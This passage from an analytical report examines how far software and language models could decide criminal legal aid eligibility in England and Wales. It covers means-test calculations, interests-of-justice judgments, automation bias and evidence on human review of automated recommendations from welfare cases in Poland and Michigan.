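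Their weighting is 1 + 0.64 + 0.38 = 2.02. Dividing £34,000 by 2.02 gives an adjusted income of £16,832, so he goes to the second step. The living allowance is £5,676 × 2.02 = £11,466. Subtracting this, the housing costs and the tax from £34,000 leaves £2,834, which is £564 below the limit, so he passes.

The table changes one fact at a time, allowing for the extra tax on higher pay.

| Change | Household income | Adjusted income | Disposable income | Result |
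|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £34,000 | £16,832 | £2,834 | Pass |
| His latest payslip is £100 higher | £35,200 | £17,426 | £3,698 | Fail |
| The couple separate and he moves out | £24,000 | £24,000 | Not calculated | Fail |
| The agency uses last year's tax record | £38,000 | £18,812 | £5,714 | Fail |

In the second row, he earned an extra £100 from overtime in the month before he applied. Multiplied by twelve, that becomes £1,200 a year, or £864 after tax, which is more than his margin. Under the manual, caseworkers should use the most recent payslip but consider whether it shows the applicant's usual income or a one-off payment. A caseworker who spots the overtime can ignore it, but a program that multiplies every payslip by twelve will refuse him. For seasonal workers, however, caseworkers should turn the latest payslip into an annual figure under the manual, so an ice cream seller's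 chances of qualifying depend on the month in which the police charge him.

In the third row, the man fails even though the household has lost £10,000, because living alone gives him a weighting of 1, which puts him above the upper threshold before his rent is considered. Deciding whether he counts as living with a partner can take judgment. A couple can separate and stay in the same home, and unmarried partners count as a couple only if they see themselves as one, which usually involves pooling some money. The agency also ignores a partner's income if the partner is the alleged victim or a prosecution witness.

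The £28,000 in the last row is what he earned in a previous job. The English rules require current income, so using the old figure would be a mistake.

An applicant who fails can ask for a hardship review. The agency then deducts extra spending such as loan repayments. If the applicant's disposable income is still over £3,398, it also deducts what a solicitor would charge privately. Suppose the man who moved out now pays £9,600 a year in rent and council tax, which gives him a disposable income of £5,524. If his solicitor estimates the cost of the case at £1,500, the manual's average for a magistrates' court defence, he has £4,024 left and fails again. He passes if the estimate is £2,500, which leaves him £3,024.

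The solicitor has to itemise this estimate hour by hour, and the applicant can ask for another review if the case later turns out to need an expert witness. The income limit is fixed only for people who don't ask for a review, because a review can make the means test depend on a forecast of how much work the defence will take.

### What official records can supply

The benefit check is already automated. When a lawyer enters a client's details in the online application, a live link to the Department for Work and Pensions confirms within moments whether the client receives a qualifying benefit. The result is conclusive only if the client's date of birth, National Insurance number and first three letters of the surname exactly match the department's records. About a third of inconclusive results come from a wrong date of birth, sometimes because the day and month are swapped. The surname check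 fails most often for clients from cultures that don't commonly use the terms "first name" and "surname".

The link can also miss people whose claims the department keeps outside its database, for instance because they don't have a National Insurance number yet. After a failed check, the applicant can continue the application by sending proof of the benefit or answering the full set of financial questions. But the people who have to do this extra work are more likely to be foreign, and may be doing it in the days before a hearing.

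Tax and payroll records can show an applicant's wages and tax, but the agency usually learns about rent, childcare costs, informal maintenance and help from relatives only from the applicant and whatever papers they can produce.

For *self-employed people*, even an accurate and recent tax record gives the wrong figure. The agency adds back some expenses that the tax authority allows, such as depreciation and the cost of a home office. Suppose a decorator is single and his tax return shows a profit of £20,000 after deducting £1,500 for depreciation and £1,500 for his home office. For legal aid, his income is £23,000, which is above the upper threshold. A program that copied the £20,000 would send him to the second step, where he might pass.

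People without a fixed address can pass the benefit check, because it doesn't use an address. An applicant who receives no benefits and lives on help from friends must put a value on that help, and the caseworker uses that figure. The agency posts the applicant his copy of the decision unless the application includes a request to send it care of his solicitor.

People in custody have the least access to their papers. If a court has remanded an applicant, he can declare his own income and the agency will process a magistrates' court application without payslips. But someone whom the police bring to court from their own cells, such as the man in the earlier example, has to produce evidence first or wait until the court decides on bail. His lawyer can reserve a date online so that a later grant also covers the first hearing.

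The online form won't accept an application if certain answers are missing, and the manual gives lawyers workarounds for a few situations. If a client on benefits in an urgent Crown Court case is in police custody and doesn't know his National Insurance number, the lawyer should tick the box for court custody and explain in a free-text field that the client is not in court custody. If a client is too ill to give instructions and nobody can sign for him, the lawyer may enter "0.00" for an unknown amount, again with an explanation.

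These workarounds are sensible as long as a caseworker reads the explanation. A program that read only the boxes would treat a man whose income nobody knows as having none. Anyone who later trained a model on these records would be using entries that both the lawyer and the caseworker knew were false.

Linking more databases would fill some of the gaps but would increase the damage from a theft. In April 2025 the Legal Aid Agency discovered a cyber-attack on its digital systems. Most of the stolen legal aid data relates to applications, claims and payments between January 2007 and May 2025, but about 250,000 records are older, the earliest from 1978 (Legal Aid Agency, 2026). The thieves also took some probation data. The agency has no indication that anyone has published or shared the material.

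### What the interests of justice test asks

A case that goes to the Crown Court for trial passes the interests of justice test automatically. In the magistrates' courts, an official has to apply the factors in section 17 of the *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012*. The Legal Aid Agency's *Interests of Justice Guidance* explains how to apply them.

| Factor | What the official has to predict or judge |
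|---|---|
| Loss of liberty | Whether custody, including a suspended sentence, is likely; a mere risk is not enough |
| Loss of livelihood | Whether the outcome would cost the applicant his job, and whether a lawyer could help prevent that |
| Serious damage to reputation | What reputation he has now, and what a conviction for this offence would do to it |
| A substantial question of law | Whether a difficult legal point may arise, beyond a dispute about the facts |
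| Ability to understand the proceedings or state his own case | How much language, disability, illiteracy or age would hold him back in this particular case |
| Tracing, interviewing or expert cross-examination of witnesses | What the trial will involve and how much skill the questioning will need |
| The interests of another person | Whether someone else, usually a witness, would suffer if he defended himself |

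Loss of liberty is the factor a program could come closest to working out. Sentencing guidelines give a starting point for each offence, and the agency applies a strong presumption in favour of legal aid if that starting point is custody. The same presumption applies if a conviction would put the applicant in breach of a suspended sentence, or if he is in court for breaching a community order a second time. A program with the right records could check all of this.

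The agency has no access to the Police National Computer or to court files, so it knows about previous convictions and the alleged offence only from the application. Its officials won't accept a bare statement that the client "has relevant previous convictions". In a cannabis case they want to know how many plants there were, because the sentence depends on it.

The other factors require more imagination. To decide whether a case needs expert cross-examination, the official has to picture a trial that may be months away, with witnesses he has never met. Needing an interpreter isn't enough to justify legal aid, but having one isn't a reason to refuse it. Several factors can justify legal aid together even if none would alone, and officials may consider relevant reasons that the Act doesn't list. If the decision is finely balanced, the applicant gets the benefit of the doubt, provided the form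 contains enough detail for a competent decision.

Citing a High Court case about the Highgate justices, the guidance also tells officials not to grant or refuse every application on a particular charge without considering each one properly. A predictive model therefore could not decide applications by the charge alone under this guidance.

### An application on which officials could differ

Suppose the man in the earlier example denies common assault and says the other man hit him first. The prosecution has two witnesses, the complainant and a passer-by. The sentencing guideline for these facts starts at a community order. A court fined him for a public order offence eight months ago. He speaks little English, and the court has booked an interpreter.

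One official refuses the defendant legal aid. Custody is possible but unlikely, and a community order doesn't normally count as loss of liberty. After such a recent conviction, it is hard to argue that another would seriously damage his reputation. Self-defence isn't necessarily complicated, because he only has to raise it and the prosecution then has to disprove it. The interpreter will help him follow the hearing, and the court's legal adviser has a duty to assist defendants who have no lawyer.

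Another official grants the application. An interpreter can't give advice, and the man would have to question his accuser through one about who struck first, then challenge the passer-by. In Luke Matara's 2005 case, the High Court found that poor English undermined his ability to state his own case, and held that an interpreter did not in itself remove the need for a lawyer. The official concludes that the factors taken together are at least finely balanced, which is enough.

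Both officials have followed the guidance. They disagree about how well this man could question two witnesses, which they couldn't learn from statistics on similar charges. If the accuser were his partner, that could settle the disagreement. Under the guidance, a contested trial would then be highly likely to qualify, mainly because he shouldn't cross-examine her himself.

### Why past decisions are a poor guide to entitlement

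An agency with thousands of old files could train a model to predict what an official would decide. The model would copy the officials' mistakes and could multiply them.

Suppose a model has the same data on each of 1,000 past applicants, 600 of whom were entitled to legal aid. Officials granted aid to 420 of those 600 and to 20 of the other 400, and refused the remaining 560. If the model recommends whatever officials did most often, it will recommend refusing all 1,000. Following its recommendations would wrongly deny aid to 600 people, whereas officials wrongly denied it to 180. The recommendations would still match 56% of the officials' decisions, the highest rate possible when everyone in the group gets the same recommendation.

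The effect can also help applicants. If the officials had recognised 540 of the 600, they would have granted aid to most of the group. The model would then recommend a grant for everyone, which would correct the remaining 60 wrong refusals but add 380 wrong grants. Following the majority has the advantage of reducing differences between individual officials, but the old decisions alone don't show whether the majority was right.

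The way the agency records refusals makes this worse. It tells officials to refuse an application that contains too little information, rather than return it, and to count this as a refusal in the statistics. A model trained on these records would associate short applications with refusal. A client who badly needs a lawyer could then get a low score because his solicitor filled in the form hurriedly.

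A wrongly refused applicant's file doesn't show what the correct decision would have been, and neither does the result of the criminal case. A man may go to prison because he had no lawyer, or be released because he had one. The guidance includes the second point in its instruction that a hearing's outcome shouldn't decide an application officials consider afterwards. Successful appeals correct some refusals, but only for people who appealed.

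Past decisions may also reflect outdated guidance. Domestic abuse guidelines that took effect in May 2018 made clear that serious psychological harm can make custody likely even when physical injuries are slight. A model trained mostly on earlier common assault cases would underestimate how many defendants in such domestic abuse cases need a lawyer. Defence lawyers could decide a sample of the earlier cases again, but they too would disagree about some applications like the one above.

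### Language models that read the rules

An agency can avoid part of this problem by giving a language model the text of the eligibility rules instead of training it on past decisions. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tried this with civil legal aid for tenants in Missouri. Their screening tool used ordinary code to check fixed conditions, such as where the tenant lived, and a language model to apply each legal aid programme's rules about which housing problems it accepted.

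The researchers produced 16 short scenarios with ChatGPT's help, edited them, and decided the right response to each under the rules of three programmes. They gave the 48 combinations to eight models, which had to accept the application, deny it or ask a question. The instructions were meant above all to prevent the models from turning away people who qualified.

GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the other models scored between 0.56 and 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it gives a certain answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. The researchers think GPT-4-turbo led because they had used it to refine their instructions.

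In 384 responses, the eight models asked 83 unnecessary questions, wrongly accepted 49 applications and wrongly denied three. Six models made no wrong denials, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they denied only 28% to 44% of the applications they should have denied. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo denied 64% and 76% of them and made all three wrong denials. The published scores imply that GPT-4-turbo was wrong in one of its 20 denials and GPT-4o-mini in two of its 18. These numbers are too small for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a model that saves staff more work may also turn away more people who qualify.

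The wording of the rules seemed to matter too. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.94 with the longest and most detailed set but 0.69 with a shorter set that listed 12 separate grounds for taking a case.

A managing lawyer at one of the programmes also rated 11 longer conversations between GPT-4-turbo and a simulated tenant. The lawyer considered the result correct in 73% of them, but said the tool had missed a question that would have improved the interview in 63%. For example, it did not always account for how serious a flimsy door or lock can be. The lawyer still gave the tool full marks for overall satisfaction, so an agency shouldn't rely on staff satisfaction to judge such a tool.

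All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes with the same rules. Its answers would still depend on what the applicant tells it, and testing it would still require someone to judge the right answer in each case.

GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the researchers' answers nine times. When the researchers checked, they found that two of the nine were their own mistakes, because they had overlooked that tenants in Kansas City qualify if they are merely at risk of eviction. They attributed a third disagreement to ambiguous rules.

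### How officials do without software

Legal aid officials can also get basic facts wrong. In February 2026 the High Court quashed a refusal of civil legal aid to a woman with severe anorexia, as Solicitors Journal's *EB v Director of Legal Aid Casework* reports. She had taken psilocybin, a controlled drug, in a clinical trial and found it helped. She wanted a lawyer to help her apply for a licence to continue the treatment.

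The official thought she wanted to take the drug without supervision, but the application concerned treatment under medical supervision. The official also weighed the benefit against a cost of about £180,000, when the proposed cost was around £40,000. The decision contained no analysis of how her illness affected her ability to handle the application alone. The Director argued that the result would have been much the same with the correct facts, but the judge did not accept this, and by then the decision was more than a year old.

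A simple program could have compared the cost in the decision with the cost in the application and flagged the difference. Software might not have caught the misunderstanding about supervision, since a language model can misread an application too. The missing analysis is awkward for people who want a human to decide every case, because attention to personal circumstances is one of their main reasons. But this is one case about exceptional civil funding, so it can't show how often officials make such mistakes in routine criminal applications.

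Concerns about inconsistent decisions on criminal legal aid go back at least to 2008, when the agency's predecessor and the court service held workshops on how officials apply the interests of justice test. Those workshops led to the first version of the guidance, which was meant to make decisions better and more consistent. The guidance gives no figure for how inconsistent decisions were.

The guidance cites court rulings that show how refusals can go wrong. In one from 1997, a woman charged with driving over the alcohol limit said someone had spiked her drinks. The High Court held that she should have legal aid because she needed a scientific expert and a solicitor's help to find witnesses and draw out their evidence.

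People also make calculation errors. In one worked example in the means test manual, now in its 38th version, the agency divides £45,000 by 1.64 and gets £45,732. That answer is correct for the £75,000 household in the example, so someone probably copied a figure from the example above.

### Which parts software can decide

A rule-based program can do the sums in the means test more reliably than a person. But it needs current figures for the right people, and it must not treat a workaround on the form as a fact. As a safeguard, an agency could have the program repeat the calculation with other plausible figures, such as each of the last three payslips. If the warehouse worker passed every time, the program could approve his finances. If the result changed, or if the lawyer had written an explanation in the free-text field, a caseworker would review the application.

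Refusals on income are harder to automate than approvals. An applicant who passes on correct figures needs no further means assessment, but one who fails may still qualify after a hardship review, which can depend on how much work the defence will take. This favours automating only approvals and, at least in England and Wales, weakens the case for letting a program refuse people on a fixed income limit, unless the program first requests a cost estimate from the solicitor and a person considers it.

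Software can handle the parts of the interests of justice test that the law has already settled, such as whether a case has gone to the Crown Court for trial. If the agency gained access to court records, a program could also identify applicants who would be in breach of a suspended sentence and recommend granting them legal aid.

The government could settle more of these questions without changing the Act, because section 17 allows regulations to list circumstances in which representation counts as being in the interests of justice. If the list included every contested trial in which the defendant needs an interpreter, a program could approve the man accused of assault on this test, and officials would no longer have to guess how well he could question two witnesses. The public would also pay for lawyers for some defendants who could have managed without one. For applications outside such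 a list, software can gather the facts and flag any that are missing, but an official still has to decide whether the applicant needs a lawyer.

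## Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Suppose software recommends a grant or a refusal in 10,000 applications, and a caseworker then decides each one. All the numbers in this example are invented. The software wrongly recommends refusing 300 people, an error rate of 3%. The caseworkers have a detection rate of 40%, meaning that they notice and correct 40% of those wrong recommendations. They put 120 right, and the other 180 people go without a lawyer they were entitled to:

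wrong refusals left = applications × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

180 = 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.60

The formula leaves out the wrong refusals that reviewers themselves cause. Suppose the software also correctly recommends granting 9,400 applications. If caseworkers mistakenly overturn 1% of these, they wrongly refuse another 94 people, and the total rises to 274. If they overturn more than about 1.3%, the review causes more wrong refusals than it prevents.

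An agency that automatically granted every application the software recommended granting, and sent only the recommended refusals to staff, would avoid those 94 wrong refusals and save staff from reading 9,500 files. It would also let through some wrong grants. If the software wrongly recommended 100 grants and caseworkers would have caught 40 of them, the agency would pay about €16,400 more for lawyers, at the Irish cost of roughly €410 per certificate.

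### Ability and willingness to object

A caseworker who rarely objects to the software may be unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones, or she may often notice the bad ones and not say so. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish a signal, here a wrong recommendation, from noise.

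The method needs the share of wrong recommendations to which the reviewer objects (H, which is the detection rate if her objection settles the matter) and the share of correct ones to which she also objects (F). In the standard version of the theory, these give two scores:

ability to tell them apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to object: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A higher c means she needs stronger evidence before she objects.

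The table applies this to the 500 refusals that the software recommends in the invented example, of which 300 are wrong and 200 correct.

| Reviewer | Objects to wrong refusals | Objects to correct refusals | d′ | c | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 180 | 20 |
| Readier to object | 70% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 90 | 62 |
| Better at telling | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 90 | 20 |

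The reluctant reviewer and the one who is readier to object are equally good at spotting mistakes. Replacing the first with the second prevents 90 wrong refusals and adds 42 wrong grants. The added grants cost about €17,000, or €190 for each wrong refusal prevented. An agency could bring about much of this change by telling caseworkers to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when the recommendation is to refuse, as the English guidance already does in finely balanced cases.

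Instructions won't make either reviewer better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. That takes something they lack, such as the applicant's payslips or more practice. An experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice can't show whether they were too ready to accept recommendations or couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

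Automation bias is much older than current AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers have documented it thoroughly in aviation. It can lead a caseworker to refuse an applicant on the software's recommendation even though the payslip in the file shows a low income, or to miss a request for an interpreter because the software didn't flag it.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report experiments in the Netherlands in which people made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some participants saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. Those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who saw the expert's. The result was the same in experiments with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants.

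Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people don't defer to a machine more than to a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people might still follow bad advice too readily from both. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation from the software might also have accepted it from a colleague, which doesn't help the applicant.

The experiment with 904 people also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants showed this tendency, and the source of the advice, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show it. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made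 officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal or leave their jobs.

In legal aid, selective adherence could reduce the benefit of review. Suppose caseworkers correct 50% of wrong refusals for applicants with Dutch names and 30% for applicants with foreign names. The average could still be 40%, and an agency that published only the average would not see the gap.

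*The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the unfair one. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

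The European experiment suggests that an authority may achieve more by spending money on making recommendations fair than on asking staff to notice unfair ones. Bias is particularly hard to see in a single file. A caseworker who reads one refused application from a man with irregular earnings can't tell that the software refuses such men twice as often as it should.

### Advice from language models

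A language model explains its recommendations in fluent prose, which could help a reader notice an error or lead them to overlook it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

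The doctors given sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically, and were free to ignore the model. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it suggests that doctors remain quite susceptible to flawed advice even after a fairly long course.

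An older experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), used a task closer to a legal aid file. Management consultants received a business problem with a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, and the notes contained the details needed to correct it. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received an overview of how to use it.

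Current models would probably solve that problem, so the experiment no longer shows what they can do. It is still relevant to what happens when a model makes a mistake. For example, an applicant's recorded income may seem high enough for him to pay for his own lawyer, while a note in the free-text field shows that he has just lost his job. A caseworker who starts from the model's summary may never read the note.

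### Where human review adds accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

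An agency can use this pattern as a rough guide for assigning staff. Software adds up wages more reliably than people do, so a caseworker who recalculates every total is likely to introduce mistakes. A caseworker who talks to an applicant can probably judge better than a program whether the applicant could question a witness. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so their average result doesn't show which legal aid tasks people do better than software.

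Limiting the reviewer's choices sometimes helps. The research review *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites work in which a system proposes a set of possible answers and the person must choose from it, which made the joint decision more accurate on certain tasks. This might suit a question such as which of four benefits an applicant receives. It would be dangerous for deciding whether to grant legal aid, because the software could leave "grant" out of the set.

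The best evidence that experienced staff can catch a system's mistakes at work comes from the child welfare office in Allegheny County, mentioned earlier as an exception to Green's argument. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied that period in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

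The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the families' records themselves and had heard the caller's account. They therefore had reason to doubt a score that looked odd beside that information. A legal aid caseworker could check a recommendation in this way only if she had information that didn't come from the software.

### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used a computed profile from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help an unemployed person could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the system, which was a simple set of written rules. It had 24 questions, and each answer scored between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of support, and a total above 59 put them in the third. People in the third profile were in practice excluded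 from most programmes, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

Eight of the answers came from data the job centre already held. A counsellor asked the other questions in an interview and ticked the answers on screen. The software then computed the profile, and the counsellor could change it.

Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry document that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. But 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile, so most offices probably knew that they could. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar figure of just under one in 100 cases.

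Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, but nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the share of mistakes they caught is unknown. If 5% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the mistakes, and if 1% were wrong, at most 58%. The true share could be lower, because some changes may have made a correct profile wrong. The ministry's training material told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers, and it treated the unemployed as people who might cheat.

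Trust in the software doesn't seem to explain the low figure. In an official evaluation reported by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Counsellors had other reasons to leave the profiles alone. They had to type a justification for any change, a message reminded them that the system recorded every change, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Many of them may have recognised bad profiles but had, in signal detection terms, a very high threshold for objecting.

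Counsellors also had little time. In 2014, each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

Override figures don't include cases where counsellors influenced the result by choosing which answer to tick. The list of 22 reasons for difficulty finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score would have been. A single answer could be worth up to 8 points, so a different tick could move someone across a threshold without the system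 recording an override.

HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that practice varied between offices. Many staff left the decision to the computer, while others treated the profile as only one part of their assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes how staff oversaw it to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology, as well as to the limits of human attention. The authority that runs a legal aid system controls most of these factors. It sets the caseload, writes the on-screen warnings and decides whether caseworkers have to justify overriding a recommendation but not accepting one.

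A legal aid authority that counted only overrides could make the same mistake. Suppose a caseworker knows the software will recommend refusal if she records that the applicant speaks adequate English. She can then decide the case by how she fills in that field. An auditor would find that she agreed with every recommendation, although she had determined several of them herself.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

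Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by unemployment benefit claimants. In some cases, the system made the finding and set the penalty with no one involved. In others, it started the case and passed it to an investigator. The state later reviewed both groups, which makes MiDAS one of the few examples that allow a comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement.

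The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer only | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate that journalists and campaigners often quote comes from an earlier, smaller review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. That review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to a union newspaper, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure is better for the computer-only findings because it covers all the cases under review.

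Cases with human involvement had far fewer reversals, but cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff had also been in contact with the claimant in the cases with human involvement. People who answer an agency's letters may differ from those who don't, and their cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start.

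The 44% is the share of penalties that were wrong, not the share of mistakes that investigators missed, because the review left out every case that an investigator dropped. Suppose 1,000 cases reached investigators and 850 of them were wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group. If the investigators kept all 150 sound cases, they would have to catch about 732 of the wrong ones, or 86%, for 44% of the remaining cases to be wrong. The true detection rate could be far lower if fewer of the cases that reached them were wrong. But when most of what a system produces is wrong, a large share of the cases that even very good reviewers approve will be wrong too.

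By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of these reversals concerned cases where the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

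Averaging produced the same kind of mistake in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Michigan's investigators could not have caught the mistake by checking the software against the agency's rules, because the rules required averaging. Excluding the averaging cases, reversals came to about 13% of the cases reviewed. On these interim figures, most of the errors came from the instruction to average, which staff and software both followed.

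Ordinary checking could have prevented some of the rest. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. A legal aid caseworker could catch both kinds of mistake with a phone call or a second look at the file before the hearing.

A reversal didn't always mean that the person had been right. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often didn't. In its final report, the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work, under pressure from politicians. The figures are therefore only a rough measure of wrong accusations of fraud,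 and a poor one of how often the system got people's income wrong.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Official advice on improving oversight tends to list sensible measures without saying how well each works. For example, the section headings of the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) call for training, explainable decisions, a clear interface and reviewers with the right expertise and intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is more cautious, and notes that research has produced inconsistent results on both training and displaying the system's confidence.

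*Deciding before seeing the advice* has some of the most direct experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the advice. Others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. Participants liked these designs less, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

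This remedy takes time, because a caseworker who decides first has to read the whole file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. An agency could limit the remedy to recommended refusals. In the invented example, that means 500 files out of 10,000, or 125 hours at 15 minutes each. But the software's recommendation would have to stay hidden from the caseworker, and if she receives only recommended refusals, she knows the recommendation before she opens the file.

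An agency could avoid that by mixing in some applications that the software would have granted. Adding one for every refusal would take another 125 hours of reading, and the agency would learn something about how its staff treat good applications.

Showing reviewers the underlying documents helps them catch wrong recommendations if it makes mistakes easy to find. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze alone, but made little difference when checking took about as much effort with them as without.

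A link from the income figure to the exact line on the payslip would probably pass this test. A paragraph on why the applicant "appears able to afford representation" would not, because the caseworker would still have to find the payslip. The Allegheny and Michigan cases also suggest that checking against records helps. The call workers had records to compare with the score, and the Michigan agency's own files contained information that contradicted some of its wrong findings. Checking a document doesn't help if the document itself is wrong, as a mistranslated statement would be.

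*A second reviewer for refusals* looks worthwhile in theory. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of wrong refusals, two catch 64%, and the number of people still wrongly refused falls from 180 after the first review to 108. The second reviewer would need 90 hours to read 360 files. At €40 an hour, that is €3,600, or €50 for each of the 72 additional people who get a lawyer, not counting the cost of any correct refusals the reviewer overturns.

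However, the reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they see the same file and recommendation, and the second also sees that the first agreed with it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flying task. The crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system, and as likely to miss a problem it failed to report. If the second reviewer caught only 15% of the wrong recommendations the first had missed, she would help 27 people instead of 72, at a cost of €133 each.

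A second review may still be worthwhile, given how much a wrong refusal can harm a defendant. It would probably be more useful to the agency if the second reviewer saw neither the recommendation nor the first decision. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on legal aid applications.

In the same experiment, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing problems that the system hadn't reported. Trained caseworkers might therefore question a recommended refusal but still overlook a missing fact that the system hadn't flagged.

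There is little evidence that giving reviewers more time helps them catch wrong recommendations, though most people would expect it to. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that more time, along with an explanation, helped people move away from an AI's answer when the AI was unsure and wrong. The Polish interviews show how little can be checked in five minutes, but the counsellors had other reasons not to object, so more time alone might not have changed much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, lists a large number of applicants and limited time as reasons why a reviewer of software that scores job interviews might miss its faults, but this is an illustration, not a measured effect.

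Longer checks would also lengthen the queue, though staff could protect applicants due in court soon by checking files in order of hearing date.

### From welfare and lending to legal aid

No study reports how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations in criminal legal aid, and the 40% in the opening example shouldn't be taken as an estimate. Results from other fields apply better to some parts of the decision than to others.

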